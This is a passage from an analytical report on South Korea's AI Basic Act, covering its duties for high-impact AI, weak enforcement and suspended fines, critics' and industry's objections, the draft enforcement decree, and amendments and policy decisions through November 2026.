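Article 34 requires a plan for managing risks, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight, and records of all this. The explanation must give the main criteria behind a result and an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible. The presidential AI committee can add further measures. These items match Article 28 of Jeong's bill almost exactly. The four groups had called that article thin and said that without penalties it was practically ineffective.

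Article 35 is weaker still, requiring operators only to "endeavor" to assess how high-impact AI affects basic rights. The Human Rights Commission had wanted assessments to be mandatory. As an incentive, the Act requires state bodies to give preference to products that have been assessed. This could matter to firms that sell to ministries, but hardly at all to those that sell to private employers.

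### Powers used afterwards

The ministry enforces the duties mainly through Article 40, which lets it investigate when it finds or suspects a breach of the labelling duties, Article 32 or Article 34, or when someone reports one. Its officials can enter a firm's offices and examine its records. If they confirm a breach, the minister can order the firm to stop or correct it. Under Article 43, a firm that disobeys the order pays a fine of up to 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars. By comparison, the EU can fine a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for using a prohibited AI system. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the South Korean government has since suspended fines for at least a year.

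The ministry can investigate when it suspects a breach or receives a report, even if no harm has occurred. This departed further from the permissive approach than removing the clause did. Without Article 40, the duties in Article 34 would have been nearly as unenforceable as those the groups had criticised. Yet the ministry added the article in a single day, for reasons that apparently had more to do with deepfakes than with hiring or credit.

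The sanctions are still lenient. A firm that ignores Article 34 is not fined if it obeys the ministry's order once caught. Only failing to notify users and failing to appoint a representative lead directly to a fine, and both duties are cheap to meet. A firm that expects few inspections could reasonably conclude that it will save money by waiting for an order before complying.

Hiring is one of the listed areas, so the Act probably treats the tool that ranks job applicants as high-impact AI. The firm can sell it without approval, but must have a risk plan, human oversight and records by the first day of sale. Article 34 does not mention a test for bias, although a serious risk plan would include one. The firm must also tell "users" that the tool uses AI, and "users" again most naturally means the employer. If the firm does none of this, a rejected applicant can report it, but only if she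 suspects that a machine ranked her. The ministry then orders the firm to comply, but the order does not help the parents whom the tool has already marked down.

Sangchul Park considers this emphasis on users a basic error, because an AI system can harm people who have no contract with its maker. He compares this approach with environmental law, which protects everyone a dangerous product may affect, not just the buyer. On his reading, the impact assessment is the only regulatory duty in the Act that protects affected persons, and it is not compulsory.

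### The critics' assessment

Chang and colleagues count the absence of "allow first, regulate later" among the Act's improvements on the government's bill, along with the ministry's new powers, the stronger labelling rules, the inclusion of pupil assessment and even the weak duty to assess impacts. The Act also defines affected persons and lets them file reports and complaints. Under Article 3, they should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of AI decisions that significantly affect them, as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

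They nevertheless list the rights of affected persons as a gap. Article 3 states a principle, but the Act gives an applicant no procedure for demanding the explanation and no remedy if the firm refuses.

They also criticize the weak penalties, the optional impact assessment, the range of high-impact AI, and the fact that makers of general-purpose AI don't have to disclose training data. They think it is unclear whether the Act covers emotion recognition, AI that courts use in their judgments, or systems meant to influence elections.

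The Act also does not ban any AI practices. The government argued that only the EU had such bans and that they could hinder industry. In this respect the Act is more permissive than negative regulation requires. Other laws may still forbid particular uses of AI.

The merged bill also added a new gap. Article 4(2) excludes AI used only for national defence or security, and leaves it to a presidential decree to specify which systems those are. Chang and colleagues say that the National Intelligence Service asked for this. In the judiciary committee, two weeks after the declaration of martial law, the opposition member Kim Yong-min objected that a decree could exclude almost anything. He asked whether the state could use such AI to track legislators, as he said it had during the recent events. The minister, now Yoo Sang-im, replied that the Assembly could pass a separate law on defence if necessary,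 according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. The critics would have preferred the Act to cover these systems until a special law replaced it. The Act as passed imposes no duties on them, and no one is obliged to write a separate law.

### Whether the general clause still applies

The Act does not require a general licence before sale, so firms can enter the market freely unless another law prevents them, but it does not state this as a principle. Its official English table of contents (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) has no article on "allow first, regulate later". An amendment that the Assembly passed on 31 December 2025 did not restore one. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the amendment's changes included renaming the presidential AI committee and creating a legal basis for AI research institutes.

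Deleting the clause from an AI bill did not repeal the provision it was modelled on, Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, which on its face still covers AI. The AI Basic Act has its own article on its relationship to other statutes, and Kim Hyun, an opposition member, told the judiciary committee that special provisions in other laws take precedence over the Act. But Article 5-2 is a general instruction to rule-makers, not a special provision on AI, so that rule does not settle whether Article 5-2 still applies to AI.

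Most likely, Article 5-2 cannot cancel duties that the Assembly has expressly imposed, such as those in Article 34, but still applies where the AI Basic Act leaves officials a choice. If so, removing the clause weakened the permissive approach less than either side suggested. The Act left officials many choices, including the computing threshold for large models, any further areas of high-impact AI and the details of operators' duties.

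## How the law has been applied, 2025 to 2026

The science ministry had about thirteen months to write the enforcement decree between the Assembly's vote and the Act's entry into force, and industry asked for more time. At a committee hearing on 25 February 2025, Park Seong-ho, who chairs the Korea Internet Corporations Association, proposed that the articles promoting AI take effect first and the regulatory articles follow in stages, with a grace period of two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. He argued that Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, so enforcing the regulation first could burden the whole industry.

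While it lasts, a grace period affects firms in much the same way as "allow first, regulate later", but it ends on a fixed date, whether or not AI has harmed anyone by then.

Firms also feared the power to investigate under Article 40, and speakers at the hearing worried that competitors would file false complaints. Park said the ministry had promised to use the power as little as possible. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that in April the ministry told small firms the decree might create exceptions to investigations. The firms were not satisfied, because the ministry gave no criteria and officials could interpret "exceptions" as they liked. One start-up representative said that answering a single malicious complaint could destroy a company that has no legal team.

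### The draft decree

The ministry missed its own June 2025 deadline and published a first draft on 8 September. A revised draft followed on 12 November, with forty days for public comment. By then the government was saying it would "prioritise promotion over regulation", according to the journalist Sangeun Lee (2025) in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash*.

The drafts mostly kept the duties narrow where the Act left the ministry a choice. The ministry could have added areas of high-impact AI, but added none. It applied the duties for large models only to those trained with a total of at least 10²⁶ operations, a level that no Korean model had reached. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Seungmin Helen Lee, July 2026) still gives that threshold, although it relies on the drafts.

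ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, a critique by an American technology think tank, lists the September draft's criteria for foreign firms. A firm would need a representative in Korea if it met any one of these:

- annual revenue above 1 trillion won
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won
- an average of more than one million daily users in Korea over three months
- an order to take corrective action after a serious safety incident

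The choice of whom to treat as a business operator mattered most for ordinary people. Sangeun Lee reports that the November draft treated hospitals that use AI for diagnosis, employers that use it for hiring and banks that use it for loans as merely "users", so they did not have to explain their use of AI to anyone. In the running example, the Act imposes duties on the firm that sells the applicant-ranking tool but not on the employer that uses it to reject people.

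The criteria for a "significant impact" were also narrow. In August 2025 Hyundai Steel had deployed robotic patrol dogs at its Dangjin plant, and critics described them as tools for monitoring workers. The draft probably did not cover them, because the accompanying guidelines generally excluded surveillance technology that poses no direct danger to life or physical safety.

### The Human Rights Commission's opinion

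The Human Rights Commission issued an opinion on the draft on 21 December 2025. Eight days later, more than a dozen Korean civil society groups endorsed the opinion in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. The table compares the Commission's main requests, as the groups summarise them, with the drafts.

| Subject | Draft decree | What the Commission wanted |
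|---|---|---|
| High-impact areas | No additions to the Act's list | Specific areas, including at least emotion recognition in workplaces and schools |
| Affected persons | No provisions for job applicants, patients or loan applicants | Provisions to protect them among the operators' duties |
| Large models | Duties from 10²⁶ operations | Duties from 10²⁵ operations |
| Defence and security | The heads of the intelligence service, defence ministry and police decide which systems the Act excludes | A narrower exclusion, with deliberation by the National AI Strategy Committee |
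| Operators' records | Five years | Ten years |
| Impact assessments | Affected groups, rights at risk, effects and ways to reduce them | Also a check of the system's purpose, and a new assessment before major changes |
| Investigations | Exceptions | No exceptions |

The Commission objected to the last item because the Act had not authorised the ministry to create such exceptions by decree. The objection is serious, since the Assembly had voted for the power to investigate and the ministry was narrowing it through a rule that needs no vote.

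The request about affected persons mattered more for most people, because they are far more likely to be rejected as applicants than to encounter a model near the computing threshold. However, a decree can only fill in the details of a statute. It could have required operators to consider applicants in their risk plans, but it probably could not have given applicants a remedy that the Act lacks.

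Civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", citing the narrow definition of high-impact AI, the exemption of organisations that use AI on people, and the delay of fines. They also accused the ministry of favouring industry, noting that it held an explanatory session on 24 December, two days after the comment period closed. They inferred that the session was for companies, but conceded that outsiders did not know what the participants had discussed.

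### Industry's objections

Companies described the same draft as a threat to competitiveness. In December 2025 Startup Alliance surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups, and 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply, according to Seungmin Lee. The survey is good evidence that the firms needed more time or clearer instructions, but weaker evidence that the duties were too heavy, because a firm can be unprepared for a light duty that it does not understand.

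ITIF argued that training computation is a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is, since small adjustments after training can greatly change what the model does. It wanted the Assembly to drop the threshold and have the state's AI Safety Institute test models after deployment. It also thought the self-assessments and risk plans for high-impact AI would produce paperwork without making systems safer. It wanted each ministry to set measurable standards for the AI systems in its field instead. It added that users can easily remove labels from AI output.

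Testing after deployment is close to "regulate later", and in the hiring example it would find the bias only after the tool had ranked real applicants. A measurable standard, such as a rule that a hiring tool must not score parents lower than equally able applicants, would apply from the first day and protect applicants better than the Act's requirement of a risk plan. ITIF also wanted higher penalties for systemic or repeated breaches. So ITIF objected partly to the kind of duty, not only to having duties before harm.

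The two criticisms are more compatible than they sound, because unclear duties cost money for firms that try to comply, while firms that ignore them lose little under weak enforcement. "Virtually non-existent" exaggerates how little the Act requires, but it fairly describes the risk a firm took by ignoring the Act in 2026.

### What the government suspended and what firms must still do

The Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with a guidance period of at least one year during which the government does not impose fines. The lawyer 이 (2026) reports in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* that investigations are also suspended during this period. The ministry can fine a firm for breaching Article 34 only if the firm disobeys a corrective order, and an order follows an investigation, so suspending investigations also prevents new corrective orders and the fines that depend on them.

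Article 40 remains in force, so the ministry could presumably still investigate after a serious accident. If it investigated only in such cases, its enforcement would follow "regulate later" quite closely, although the duties would not.

The duties have applied since January. 이 stresses that the government has suspended the sanctions, not the obligations, and that a company must check before launch whether its system is high-impact. The ministry's guidelines divide this check into two steps. The first is whether the system works in one of the listed areas. This depends on how the AI is used, not on the company's industry, so a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI has a hiring system. The second is how serious the effects could be, which depends on their scope and frequency, the consequences of a malfunction, and how much people actually intervene.

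Software that corrects spelling in CVs is unlikely to qualify as high-impact, but software that ranks the candidates may well. A company cannot easily avoid that classification by having an employee sign off each decision if the employee just copies the ranking. The company should record its reasons for concluding that a system is not high-impact, because otherwise it cannot prove that it checked. If the system qualifies, the company must comply with Article 34, which requires it, among other things, to publish contact details for the person who oversees the system.

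The duties to notify users and label AI output also apply. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, 이 (2026), another lawyer at the same firm, notes exceptions where the use of AI is already obvious or where a business uses it only for internal work. People may be able to see or hear the label, or it may be readable only by machines. If a business uses a label that only machines can read, the ministry's guidelines require it to tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output.

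The same column compares Korea with the EU, which has postponed its rules on stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. Korea postponed only the penalties, so in late 2026 the seller of a hiring tool had more obligations under this part of Korean law than under its European counterpart, though enforcement was unlikely.

### The first months in force

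Some companies acted without the threat of fines. Naver, Kakao, the three large telecommunications companies and the AI developer Upstage set up safety teams and risk management systems, and labelled more of their AI output, according to 한 (2026) in *AI기본법 후속 개정안 시행…한국 AI 산업 시험대*. These are mostly large firms with reputations to protect, so their conduct is weak evidence of how smaller sellers of hiring or credit software behave.

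Many firms still did not know what the law required. By September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Sun Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, said people could reasonably disagree about what a "significant impact" is. He wanted the criteria in a statute or binding regulation so that firms could predict the result.

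In response, the ministry set out to revise its guidelines. 서울신문's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026) reports that the ministry aimed to finish the revision in January 2027 and publish it by the end of June at the latest. The ministry can change guidelines quickly, but they do not give firms the certainty Sun asked for.

Neither 한's July report nor press coverage of a November legal seminar mentions any investigation, order or fine under the Act. This is only weak evidence that there were none, but none would be expected during the suspension.

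### Negative regulation returns in the AI Action Plan

In February 2026, a month after the Act took effect, the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy, adopted an action plan for 2026 to 2028. The plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), explicitly adopts negative regulation, under which the state allows everything in principle and prohibits by exception, and calls for AI to be the first field regulated this way. It also calls for a complete shift from "prior control" to after-the-fact support based on autonomy and responsibility.

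The committee expected legal obstacles to doing this everywhere at once, so it proposed "AI negative regulation pilot zones", where the government would try the approach before extending it nationwide. The Park Geun-hye government had proposed similar zones, free of certain regulations, a decade earlier.

The document also serves as the basic plan that the Act requires every three years. The Assembly passed the Act without the permissive principle, and the government then put a version of the principle into this plan. The plan cannot remove the Act's duties, but it sets the direction for ministries' rule changes.

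The committee openly disliked the Act's regulatory articles, which it considered insufficiently clear, fair, practicable and consistent with international rules. It first considered postponing and amending the Act, but settled for amending it after it took effect because of constraints such as the need to negotiate with the Assembly. It also proposed that the government stop applying the Act alongside a sector's own law once the responsible ministry has updated that law.

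The plan takes a similar approach to copyright. Developers could train on a work first and pay compensation later if no market exists for licensing it and its owner has not objected. On cybersecurity, however, the plan calls for a shift from responding to attacks to preventing them.

### Amendments and new bills

The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 mainly promote the AI industry. State bodies must give priority to AI products when buying goods and services, and the science minister can certify that a product uses AI, which gives its maker advantages in public tenders. The state may also help pay for AI services for people who have difficulty accessing them, such as disabled people, older people and jobseekers. edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026), a six-month review published that day, found that industry was still unsure about the criteria for high-impact AI.

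Between 22 June and 3 August, legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act further, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. None of them, as 안 describes them, restores the old clause. The closest is Lee Hoon-gi's bill, which would state as a principle that developers may use non-personal training data.

Two of the sponsors had included "allow first, regulate later" in their bills of 2024. Kim Seong-won now proposed that the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. He argued that high-performance models were making such threats real, so his new bill fits the principle of adding rules as dangers appear. Kim Woo-young's bill would relax the law by exempting simple editing, such as colour correction, from the labelling duty.

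Other bills would tighten the Act. Kim Hyun's bill would require businesses to set limits in advance on what an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, may do. Jeon Jong-deok's would extend the high-impact AI category to systems that assign work and manage staff, which might bring some workplace monitoring under the Act.

### The decision of November 2026

By 19 October 2026 members of the 22nd Assembly had introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous term. The National AI Strategy Committee responded on 6 November with a framework for AI legislation (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Under the framework, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before proposing new ones. Defence and national security are an exception because the Act excludes them, and the committee will consider a separate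 law for them. Critics had wanted rules for this area since 2024.

The committee preferred to clarify existing rules for companies rather than add duties. It would seek rapid legislation if the misuse of AI created a real risk to people's lives, bodies or basic rights that existing law could not easily deal with.

This takes the approach of the dropped clause but applies it only to new rules, so the duties already in the Act remain. It is more precise than the summaries of the 2022 bill because it specifies the interests that justify action and refers to a risk rather than to harm that has already happened. Like Article 5-2 of the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, it is addressed to the people who draft rules.

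Ten days later, speakers at a public seminar pointed out that those duties leave much unclear. The lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loans (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Because the bank provides customers with loans, not AI, it might argue that it is not an AI business under the Act and need not tell applicants about the system. Kang did not accept that the law exempts such banks, but wanted legislators to rule out this reading. Otherwise, applicants who do not know that AI was involved cannot easily challenge the result. An employer that builds its own AI hiring tool could make the same argument.

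Jung Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said the Act does not adequately address compensation or how developers and operators should share responsibility. He wanted AI agents to leave records that investigators could use to reconstruct an accident. But he warned against adding regulation merely because people expect a problem, and asked legislators to assess a rule's social and economic effects first. These positions are consistent. If the state intends to correct more problems after they occur, it needs good records and a workable route to compensation, and the Act is weak on both.

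The government can end the suspension on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. If the new guidelines on high-impact AI are not ready by then, it will have to extend the suspension or begin fining firms while it is still rewriting the criteria.
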